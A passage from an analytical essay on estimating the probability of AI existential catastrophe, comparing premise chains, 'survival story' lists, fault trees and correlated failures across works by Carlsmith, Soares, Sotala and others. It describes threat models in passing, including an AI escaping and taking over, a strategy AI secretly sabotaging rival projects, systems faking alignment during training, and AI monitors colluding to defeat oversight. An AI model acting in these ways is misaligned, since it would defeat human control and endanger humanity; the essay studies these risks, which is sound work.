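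Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. Evolution didn't select people for scientific ability, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head within a second. In Go, only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. AlphaGo Zero needed about 72 hours of playing itself to surpass what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years. He also guessed that computers are already powerful enough to run an AGI.

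These are reasons to expect AI systems that are much better than people at science. Bensinger calls the Go example a strong hint, not a proof, and the weaker player in a board game cannot unplug the opponent. In his reply he argues for the missing premise, as titotal had asked, but the premise still needs its own probability, which Carlsmith gives it as premise 5 of his chain.

Another commenter, RAB, objected that Soares had left out other ways to survive, such as a huge effort after a serious accident, a much later arrival of AGI, or slow progress once it arrives. Soares had dismissed the hope of learning from accidents as wishful thinking. RAB also complained more broadly that Soares stated his beliefs without arguing against informed people who disagree. Bensinger answered that the post was meant for readers who knew MIRI was pessimistic but didn't understand why anyone there called the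 risk disjunctive. The post does explain why, but it is weak evidence that the risk is above 90%.

### When any one of several things is enough

Carlsmith's own optimism rests on favourable possibilities for many separate questions rather than on a list of requirements. He told Soares that he puts more weight on the chances that alignment is easy, that AI takes longer to arrive, and that its abilities grow gradually. He also puts more weight on the chances that the most useful systems are not APS systems and that governments are competent or cautious enough to help. He gives a significant chance to "no" on several premises where Soares is above 90% for "yes", and he says "this adds up".

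*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, bases a full argument on this kind of list. It starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways in which one premise or the other could fail.

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds systems that powerful.
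- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to them.
- **Alignment:** the systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have that goal, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

These have been compared to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

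They define catastrophe somewhat differently from Carlsmith. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They also look a few thousand years ahead, while Carlsmith stops at 2070, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with his.

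Each story is difficult in large part because it must hold for so long. A ban would have to last for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that Three Mile Island badly hurt nuclear power in the United States, but no such accident has held a technology back for a thousand years. AI systems could count as aligned even if they just took no interest in humans and flew off into space, but developers would then go back to building systems they could use. Oversight depends on people and switches that can fail. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

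This is similar to the board-game comparison, since surviving one dangerous moment isn't enough unless the world is stable afterwards.

Cappelen and colleagues also rely less on instrumental convergence than many arguments for AI risk do. They sympathized with a critic who objected that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to wipe anyone out. They replied that they need instrumental convergence only to lower their estimate of the chance of alignment by a few percentage points. They also doubt alignment for other reasons, such as competition for scarce resources and the weakness of current methods.

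To get a probability of catastrophe, they multiply the chance that technical plateau fails by the chance that cultural plateau then fails, and so on through all four layers. They work through the estimates of several imaginary people without committing to any one set. Each figure in the table is the chance that a layer saves humanity given that the layers before it have failed.

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
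|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of holding. It puts this person's estimate of catastrophe at 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. The paper also says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that factor is the ratio between their estimates of catastrophe. Their estimates of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

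Cappelen and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They calculate that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk under 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They think the difficulties they describe make that much confidence hard to defend.

Soares should find this no more reassuring than Carlsmith's positive version, which has the same form. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is $1/2^4$, four 50% chances multiplied together. The paper uses the list to argue that the risk is *not* negligible, so the bias toward low estimates makes its case cautious. But the bias also makes the paper's 5% depend on how many stories it lists. With a fifth story at 50%, the moderate optimist's risk would fall to 3.1%.

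*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung 2025) soon added a fifth story, in which there are many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and outside anyone's control, but none can take over because the others would stop it. The original paper had counted such cases as oversight, but its arguments against oversight are mostly about human monitoring and don't clearly apply to them. Dung argues that adding a story for "everything else" wouldn't help much, because people can't estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of.

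In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story, but had some doubts about how safe it would be. The AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be more capable, and humanity might be easy to destroy even with some aligned systems on its side. They also accepted that leaving out a story makes their estimate of the risk too high, but doubted that it was much too high. They compared this to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might think of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for a reason you hadn't considered, but that would be odd.

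The comparison with a friend missing a party assumes that we can list every way humanity could survive, which is in doubt. People know why friends miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. Other philosophers found a gap in the list as soon as they read it.

An incomplete list of survival stories overestimates the risk, so Dung recommends treating its result as an upper limit and a premise chain's result as a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of them is wrong. This generalizes Soares's remedy, and it works even for someone who doubts that survival has any strict requirements.

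The two approaches also differ in the outcome they assume by default. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI risk usually start by assuming that humanity will continue and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it. Futures that nobody thought of therefore count as survival in a premise chain and as catastrophe in a list of survival stories, though neither assumption is evidence about what those futures would be like.

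### Plans and steps

A ban on dangerous AI shows how both kinds of list can be right. Cappelen and colleagues treat a ban as one of several things that would each be enough to save humanity. But they also list three conditions that must all be met for a ban to happen: decision-makers must become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate even though each of them is tempted to race ahead.

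So one can draw survival as a tree. Each branch is a plan, or simply a way things might turn out well. Survival needs at least one branch to succeed, and a branch succeeds only if all of its steps do. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance of step $j$ in plan $i$, given the steps before it, and the plans are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{survive}) = 1 - \prod_i \Bigl(1 - \prod_j p_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The inner product is the chance that a plan works, and the outer product is the chance that every plan fails.

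If there are three independent plans with three steps each, and every step has a 60% chance of success, each plan works 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time and fails 78.4% of the time. All three fail 0.784 × 0.784 × 0.784 = 48.2% of the time, which leaves a 51.8% chance of survival. The next table shows the same nine steps in three different arrangements, with the steps treated as independent.

| Chance of each step | Survival needs all nine | Three plans of three steps | Any one step is enough |
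|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% | 18.0% | 99.0% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 51.8% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 13.4% | 88.4% | over 99.99% |

If each step has a 60% chance of success, the chance of survival can be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%, depending on how the steps fit together. Moving from one outer column to the other changes the result more than doubling the chance of each step from 40% to 80%. Which plan a step belongs to is therefore a more important question than whether the step deserves 50% or 60%.

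Something is required for survival only if it is a step in *every* branch of the tree that has a real chance. Most of what Soares lists about the inside of an AGI organisation fails this test, because those steps belong to a single branch. Time comes closer to passing, since a ban takes time to negotiate and alignment research takes time to finish. But a technical plateau requires almost no action from anyone, so even time isn't a strict requirement for someone who takes that possibility seriously.

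Seen this way, Soares and Carlsmith disagree less about the steps of any one plan than about how likely the other branches are. Carlsmith gives several of his many branches a fair chance. For Soares, everything apart from the main plan, including brain emulation, a ban, and a rogue AI that fails to win, has to add up to less than 10%. That total also has to include outcomes he can't describe, since he said in reply to Carlsmith's questions that most of his hope for the future comes from some surprise he hasn't thought of. A detailed list of what his main plan requires, however convincing, can't show how likely those other possibilities are.

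A person can use the tree to check their own premise chain. Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of about 8% once APS systems are possible and affordable. With three independent plans of three equally likely steps each, a risk of 8% requires each step to have about an 83% chance of success. Someone who accepts the 8% but thinks 60% is more accurate for the steps in their own plans gets a 48% risk from the tree. They might have left out a plan, included unnecessary steps in one, or underestimated the chance of steps that people would probably manage. If they check for all of these and still estimate 60% per step, the mistake is in their premise chain.

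## Listing and counting the routes to catastrophe

The 5% Carlsmith gets from his chain of premises leaves out catastrophes in which at least one premise is false. He guesses that these add only a percentage point or two, but Soares thinks they add more. One could try to settle this by listing the *routes* to catastrophe, meaning the ways AI systems could come to disempower humanity, and adding up the ones the chain misses. But the total depends heavily on how one draws up the list.

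### Catastrophes that break a premise

Besides accidental deployment and systems built out of curiosity, Carlsmith mentions systems that fall short of the APS definition but still seek power in unintended ways. Even with the extra percentage point or two, his estimate leaves out AI systems that put the wrong people in power and misaligned systems that ruin the future without seeking power, so anyone who wants the total risk from AI has to add more for them.

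In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith asked Soares which extra routes he had in mind. Soares mostly meant accidental deployment, plus a general category of "weird and surprising violations" of one premise or another. Carlsmith suggested another route, in which alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway".

He doubts that the scenarios the premises leave out add much risk. He thinks the main stories of AI catastrophe all involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. Even premise 1 is hard to do without, in his view, because the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power applies only to systems that can plan and can see how power would help them. He didn't think the omitted scenarios made up anywhere near half of the risk.

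We can check this more exactly with his numbers. We can sort all possible futures by the first of his premises that turns out to be false. This gives a *partition*, a list of cases that don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

| First premise to fail | Chance, on Carlsmith's figures |
|---|---|
| 1. APS systems don't become possible and affordable by 2070 | 35.0% |
| 2. There are no strong incentives to build them | 13.0% |
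| 3. Safe ones aren't much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 31.2% |
| 4. Their power-seeking does less than $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% |
| 5. It never disempowers practically everyone for good | 8.1% |
| 6. It does, but the future is still good | 0.3% |
| None: all six are true | 5.1% |

If premise 4, 5 or 6 is the first to fail, a power-seeking catastrophe is almost ruled out by definition. The missing routes therefore lie almost entirely in the first three rows, where premise 1, 2 or 3 fails first. Those futures have a combined probability of 79%, so adding one or two percentage points of risk for the missing routes implies only a 1.3% to 2.5% chance of catastrophe within them.

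That seems defensible for the first row, since nobody there can afford to build APS systems before the deadline. It's less defensible for the third, where people could build safe systems without much extra trouble but might still release a dangerous one through haste or carelessness. If the chance of catastrophe in that row were 10%, it alone would add about three percentage points.

Missing routes still can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%. Catastrophe would need about a 6.5% chance across the first three rows just to raise Carlsmith's total to 10%. Soares gives an 85% chance that APS systems arrive by 2070, and his chain already accounts for 77 of those 85 percentage points, so other catastrophes involving such systems can add at most eight.

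### How published lists divide the cases

A good list of routes might still show that 2% is too low for those futures. Researchers have published several lists, which divide the subject in very different ways.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, summarises a chapter he wrote because most discussion assumed a single story. In that story a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics said, correctly in his view, that anyone telling it was adding a lot of very specific details. He therefore listed alternatives under five headings:

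- how large an advantage the AI gains over humanity
- how capable it has to be before it turns on people
- where its capabilities come from
- how it becomes free to act
- whether there is one such AI or many

Some of his alternatives are easy to overlook. An AI could take over with only the abilities it needs, such as skill at biological or cyber warfare, even if it were unimpressive at everything else. Its makers could release it on purpose, for profit or because they trusted its values. It could also be in control while officially confined, if its advice to a company had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by going against it.

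Sotala combines entries from the five headings into four example scenarios. One is the classic takeover. In another, a company's strategy AI nudges the company toward ever more power and secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. In both, an AI system seeks power. In a third, people hand over one function after another to AI systems because the systems do good work, until people depend on them completely. The systems can gain power this way without seeking it.

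In the fourth scenario, many weak AI systems turn on humanity at once. Each expects to fail, but thinks its chances would be even worse if it waited and a rival moved first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The systems seek power, but they don't permanently disempower humanity. Sotala includes disasters that kill at least ten million people without ending humanity's future, partly because the turmoil could make a later, worse failure more likely.

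Most of these variations fit inside Carlsmith's chain. His definition of an APS system already requires it to beat the best humans at only some tasks that bring power, and his middle premises describe release for profit. Sotala's list is a good answer to the claim that AI can take over in only one way, but few of its entries add risk that the chain doesn't already cover.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a *fault tree*, a kind of diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The disaster goes at the top, with its possible causes beneath it. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. Their disaster is a catastrophe brought about by an AI that has improved itself until it far surpasses people and can dominate the world. For this to happen,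 six things must all be true:

- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI able to start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree is therefore conjunctive at the top, like Carlsmith's chain, and becomes disjunctive further down. For example, the AI that starts the process could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain. Emulation in turn requires people to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the result. Adding another possible starting point to the tree raises the estimated probability of only one top-level condition, the second.

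It's easy to confuse AND gates with OR gates. Barrett and Baum write at one point that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. In their next sentence, the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining that advantage, since one working measure is then enough.

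*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a true partition, but only of omnicides, meaning events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts them into five categories. An omnicide is unintentional if nobody intended to kill. Otherwise the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Every omnicide fits at least one category. Some fit several, so Critch and Tsimerman suggest putting each event in the first category it matches.

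That rule prevents double counting, but it makes the probability of each category depend on the order of the categories. Suppose a government starts a war and an AI system uses the chaos to kill everyone. The event counts as omnicide by a state because states come before AI systems. If AI systems came first, it would count as omnicide by an AI system. A low probability for the AI category therefore wouldn't show that the aims of AI systems are a minor danger.

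Only that category requires an AI system to intend to kill, but an AI could still seek power in the others. In the example of unintentional omnicide, robots win legal rights, come to outnumber human workers and voters, and cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve. The robots end up with nearly all the power, but it is unclear from the story whether they sought it because of faulty objectives, as Carlsmith's definition requires.

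Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity survives only if it prevents all five kinds of omnicide, though one safeguard, such as a strict worldwide limit on powerful AI systems, might prevent most of them.

Other lists sort the risk by where it starts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name four similar pathways and call them "distinct but interacting". The categories in both lists overlap. If competition led a careless company to release a rogue system, the catastrophe would belong to three of the first list's four categories.

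Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step of a pathway needs its own evidence, including the last one, at which people fail to survive or recover. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, but they distinguish it from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that these outcomes can overlap. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) divides catastrophes into decisive ones, which are sudden and overwhelming, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

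| List | What it sorts by | Do the entries overlap? | Which entries require AI power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Combinations under five headings | Yes | Three of the four example scenarios |
| Barrett and Baum | Conditions joined by AND and OR | In places | All, since the AI seizes control |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who intended to kill | No, if one applies the first-match rule | At most one of the five |
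| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Source of the risk | Yes | At most rogue AI |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | How the failure starts | Yes | At most autonomous misalignment |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Sudden or gradual | They could | Neither |

### How the count changes the answer

Suppose someone gives every route on a list the same probability $p$, and the routes are independent. With $n$ routes, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

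$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At 10% each, three routes give 27%, six give 47% and twelve give 72%. If there really are twelve independent routes and each really has a 10% chance, then 72% is correct. But a person can also get from three routes to twelve by dividing each of the original three into four parts, and this changes nothing about the world. The total should stay at 27%, so each part can have only about a 2.6% chance:

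$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{12} \approx 0.27$$

| Number of routes | Chance of each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 6 | 10% | 47% |
| 12 | 10% | 72% |
| 12, from dividing the 3 correctly | 2.6% | 27% |
| 12, from dividing the 3 and guessing again | 5% | 46% |

The last row is the most worrying, because someone who halves every figure from 10% to 5% probably feels they have been careful, even though their total has risen by more than two thirds.

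Longer published lists would also produce higher totals. Someone who gave each entry a 10% probability and treated the entries as independent would get a total of 19% from a list of two and 34% from a list of four. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are mutually exclusive, so the same person would add the probabilities and get 50%.

Sotala's table is more extreme. It allows 48 combinations of its main entries, leaving aside the heading about how capable the AI must be, which is a sliding scale. Counting the subdivisions too, such as the separate reasons for releasing an AI on purpose, gives 324. If each combination had a 1% chance and all were independent, the total risk would be 38% with 48 combinations and 96% with 324. Sotala doesn't do this calculation, and it would be a mistake, because many of the combinations are versions of the same event.

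The *reverse multiple-stage fallacy* is making an event look probable by listing many ways it could happen and giving each too high a probability. It mirrors the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky described, and reluctance to give extreme probabilities can cause both.

A long list is not a fallacy in itself. If you roll a die twelve times, the chance of at least one six is 89%, which is correct because each roll really does have a one in six chance. The fallacy arises only if the separate probabilities are too high. Small probabilities are easy to overestimate, because few people could explain why a route to catastrophe deserves 2% and not 0.5%. Over thirty independent routes, 2% each gives a 45% chance of catastrophe, while 0.5% each gives 14%.

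One part of Barrett and Baum's tree has thirty boxes, each showing a way people could fail to give an AI safe goals. They divide the work into three approaches: mathematical proof, shaping the AI's goals as it grows, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways, and each failure can happen before or during the AI's rapid improvement. If each box independently has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one failure is 79%.

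But suppose success in any one line of work would be enough to make the goals safe. Each line has ten boxes and fails 40% of the time, and all three fail together only about 6% of the time. Someone who counted every box as a separate route to catastrophe would overestimate this part of the risk by a factor of twelve. Barrett and Baum also diagram the same failure a second time, organized by specific safety measures, and a reader who used both diagrams as lists of separate routes would count everything twice.

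All these calculations rely on the strong assumption of independence. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) say fault trees may be too simple to give much insight into AI catastrophes on their own, because technical, economic and political factors affect one another.

### How people judge a divided list

Psychologists have tested how people respond to lists of this kind. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to judge fault trees, with four to eight branches, for a car that fails to start. People were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out. They also judged a cause to be more important when it was split into two branches, but adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects.

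A later study, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), compared three explanations for why people overlook missing branches. When a researcher removes a branch, people should move all of its probability to the branch labelled "all other", but they move only part of it. They might doubt the story behind the tree, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or fail to think of the missing causes. Failing to think of the missing causes proved to be a broad problem, and uncertainty about the branches made the error worse in some cases.

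These two errors push estimates of AI risk in opposite directions. Carlsmith names the routes outside his chain only in a footnote, so a reader who concentrates on the six premises may give those routes too little probability. Sotala's table divides one takeover into many entries, so a reader may give it too much. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of both errors, but they concern a familiar machine whose faults a mechanic could check, and nobody knows how large the errors are for AI.

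People who don't do the arithmetic can also underestimate the total risk from a long list. Someone who reads through twelve independent routes, each with a 10% probability, might think the total risk is perhaps 20% or 30%, when it is 72%. Saying only that the case for AI risk "is disjunctive" leaves listeners to guess the total, without numbers that would help them notice if their guess is too high or too low.

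### Rules for counting routes

The entries in a list of routes to catastrophe can be counted only if each one is a whole route. "The AI escapes" and "the AI uses biological weapons" appear under different headings in Sotala's table because they can be two steps of one takeover. When they are, their probabilities should be multiplied, not added. The entries must also lead to the same outcome. If that outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, the probability of a disaster that kills ten million people must be multiplied by the chance that the disaster leads to disempowerment before it is added to the sum.

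Two routes are really one if they describe the same events in different words. If they merely overlap, a fixed order solves the problem:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = P(R_1) + P(R_2 \text{ but not } R_1) + P(R_3 \text{ but neither } R_1 \text{ nor } R_2) + \dots$$

Suppose a catastrophe caused by an AI race has a 10% chance, a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI also has a 10% chance, and half of the rogue AI catastrophes would result from a race. Counting the overlap only once gives a total of 10% + 5% = 15%, whether or not the routes are independent. This is the same method as Critch and Tsimerman's first-match rule, so the order in which the routes are counted affects each route's share but not the total.

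Every list also needs a line for "other", since leaving it out assigns it a probability of zero. Dung is right that people can't accurately estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of, but a rough number is still better than zero. One line is usually enough. Barrett and Baum put a catch-all at several levels of their tree, which is sensible in a diagram meant to be complete, but someone who gave each catch-all a cautious 5% would get a large total risk from unnamed causes.

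It helps to set a probability for "other" before listing the named routes, and to adjust it when the list changes. If you delete a route, its probability should move to "other". If you think of a new one, most of its probability should come out of "other", because the world was no safer before you thought of it. The total should rise only if the new route shows that you had underestimated the unknown ones.

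Finally, it helps to estimate the same risk twice, once with the routes merged and once with them divided. For example, in the futures where Carlsmith's third premise is the first to fail, someone might accept his guess and give catastrophe about a 2% chance. Asked about the routes separately, the same person might give 3% each to accidental deployment, to a developer who skips easy precautions, and to everything else, which comes to about 9% if the three are independent. These estimates are inconsistent. The 2% may be too low because the person hadn't pictured the particular ways things could go wrong, or the three figures may be too high because 3% felt like the lowest number they could reasonably give. Using 9% for these futures, and zero for the others where a premise fails, would raise Carlsmith's 5.1% to about 8%.

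## Allowing for routes that share causes

Most of the totals in the last section depend on the assumption that the routes to catastrophe are independent, which is probably false. A government that handles one danger from AI badly will probably handle others badly too, and if AI systems are good at hiding their aims, nearly every route becomes more likely. Allowing for these shared causes can change the total a great deal, even if the probability of each route stays the same.

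### How far the total can move

Some limits hold however the routes are related. The chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest route, because whenever that route leads to catastrophe, at least one does. It also can't be higher than the sum of all the chances. The sum counts every future in which a catastrophe happens at least once, and it counts some of them several times if routes overlap. For routes $R_1, \dots, R_n$,

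$$\max_i P(R_i) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(R_i)$$

and if the sum is over 100%, the upper limit is just 100%.

If six routes to catastrophe each have a 10% probability, the total probability of catastrophe can be anything from 10% to 60%. It is 10% if all six lead to catastrophe in the same futures, 47% if the routes are independent, and 60% if no two lead to catastrophe in the same future. Even perfect estimates of the six probabilities are therefore not enough to determine the total.

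The range of possible probabilities is just as wide for survival conditions. If humanity must meet six conditions to survive and each has a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all six is 1.6% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from zero to 50% depending on how they are related.

### Working through a common cause

A *common cause* is a single factor that raises or lowers the probability of several events together. For example, when an aircraft engine bursts, the debris can destroy several other parts at once. Safety standards often require engineers to look for such causes, according to *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015).

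The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used the example of a theatre company whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food has a 10% chance of being tainted. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, or 17% overall. Both actors would be ill 2.9% of the time if their illnesses were independent, but because they share the food, the figure is 7.3%.

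Once you know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is. This makes the calculation manageable, because you can treat the two illnesses as independent within each case and then combine the cases.

For AI, suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad world, in which each of six routes has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. There is an 80% chance of a good world, in which each has a 2.5% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall:

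$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.025 = 0.10$$

In the bad world, the chance of avoiding all six is $0.6^6$, or 4.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is 95.3%. In the good world, the chance of avoiding all six is $0.975^6$, or 85.9%, so the chance of catastrophe is 14.1%. Together these give

$$0.2 \times 0.953 + 0.8 \times 0.141 = 0.303$$

The risk is therefore about 30%, rather than the 47% it would be if the routes were independent. Doubling the list to twelve routes raises it to 41%, while assuming independence would give 72%.

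Nearly all of the increase from 30% to 41% comes from the good world. In the bad world, six routes already make catastrophe almost certain, so the extra six routes there add less than one percentage point to the total. The total for a long list therefore depends heavily on the 2.5% chance for each route in the good world, and people find small probabilities like this hardest to estimate. The next table varies that figure while keeping each route's overall probability at 10%.

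| Each route in the bad world | Each route in the good world | Six routes | Twelve routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 72% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 30% | 41% |
| 48% | 0.5% | 22% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

If the good world is completely safe, the risk cannot exceed the 20% chance of being in the bad world, however many routes there are.

The same thing happens to survival conditions. Suppose one factor sets the chance of all six conditions at 90% or all six at 10%, and the two are equally likely. Each condition still has a 50% chance, but the chance of meeting all six is now

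$$0.5 \times 0.9^6 + 0.5 \times 0.1^6 \approx 0.27$$

That is about seventeen times the 1.6% that independence gives.

A sceptic who multiplies six premises for catastrophe at 50% each makes the same mistake in the other direction. With the same shared factor, the premises should get 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% each, because every premise that comes true makes it more likely that the factor is at its high setting. Their product is again 27%. Probabilities that are conditional on the earlier premises already allow for this, but a person who gives 50% at every step hasn't used them. Shared causes therefore make both sides' multiplications less reliable, and allowing for them brings the two estimates closer together.

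### Safeguards that fail together

Shared causes of failure raise the risk when any one of several safeguards would be enough to prevent harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, so in that case ten safeguards protect no better than one.

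They then compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the techniques require fairly few resources to use on current systems: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that AI capabilities become extreme, which is the problem for human feedback, or grow in sudden jumps, which is the problem for the other two. Another is that systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.

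Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show how strongly the failures are correlated. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without both failing whenever it arises. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that the techniques fail independently, but it doesn't provide enough information to calculate a risk.

Engineers often quantify shared failures with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. If 5% of each safeguard's failures came from shared events, all ten would fail together about 0.5% of the time. Although this correlation is small by most standards, it makes a joint failure 50 million times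 more likely than if the safeguards failed independently.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses whether AI systems might secretly work together, which could defeat many safeguards at once. He thinks current systems usually fail in ways related to their assigned task, such as following the letter of an instruction but ignoring its purpose, and that they don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. If he is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, and adding monitors makes it more likely that one catches a failure. Extra monitors would be useless if the systems secretly worked together.

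Suppose three honest monitors each independently miss a dangerous action 10% of the time. All three then miss it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that all of them are colluding with the system they watch, the chance that all three miss the action rises to about 5.1%, and adding more monitors could not bring it below 5%. Barak calls his view of current systems an impression that he doesn't try to justify in the essay, and he says more capable systems might scheme.

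### What the disputants think the causes are

Soares expected readers of his long list of survival conditions to accuse him of the "dual fallacy", because he had criticised people for multiplying the steps to catastrophe and now seemed to be doing the same with the steps to survival. He accepted that his conditions are correlated, and said the main reason is that "the world is derpy", or generally incompetent. As evidence he cited the US government's response to Covid-19, saying that it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

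He also thinks people underestimate how widespread the incompetence is. Technical researchers can see that the technical work is a mess but assume the policy people have things under control, and the policy people make the opposite mistake.

Soares recognised that this correlation helps his critics. If humanity's competence largely decides whether all the conditions are met, adding conditions can't push the chance of survival toward zero. He says the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. He is right that there is some lower limit, but his is a little too high, since a competent humanity could still fail. If it had a 90% chance of meeting each of fifteen independent conditions, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all.

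The list therefore matters less to his estimate than its length suggests. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%, and that figure depends mostly on whether humanity will quickly become much more competent with AGI than he thinks it is with everything else. He says this is the only known variable that could overturn his whole argument.

The response to Covid-19 isn't enough evidence to settle that question. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggests also looking at how societies reacted to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, both much smaller disasters. He adds that some incompetence might help if it takes the form of too much caution. A government that would ban useful medical tests might also ban useful AI systems, including dangerous ones. If so, incompetence would make some of the conditions easier to meet and others harder, so the correlation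 would be weaker than Soares assumes.

Carlsmith's three candidates for a shared cause are general incompetence, a fast take-off (a rapid jump in AI capabilities), and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

Of these, a fast take-off is the most clearly a cause. It would give people less time to test systems, learn from accidents and agree on rules, and it could give one system a large lead over everything that might stop it.

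### Causes in the world and gaps in knowledge

If one of Yudkowsky's surprising claims about AI comes true, people should consider his others more likely. Whether he is right is a different kind of factor, because it links the claims without causing any of them to come true.

The same can happen with machinery. Suppose two cellars in different towns have pumps of the same new model, and nobody knows whether the model is reliable. The pumps aren't physically connected, but if one fails, that is a reason to worry more about the other, because the failure is evidence that the model is unreliable. Nuclear risk analysts also have to allow for this. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, calls it a "state-of-knowledge correlation" in its guidance.

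This distinction underlies Carlsmith's view that the difficulty of alignment is only weakly linked to when AI arrives. He calls the two "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense", so any link must come mainly from gaps in people's knowledge.

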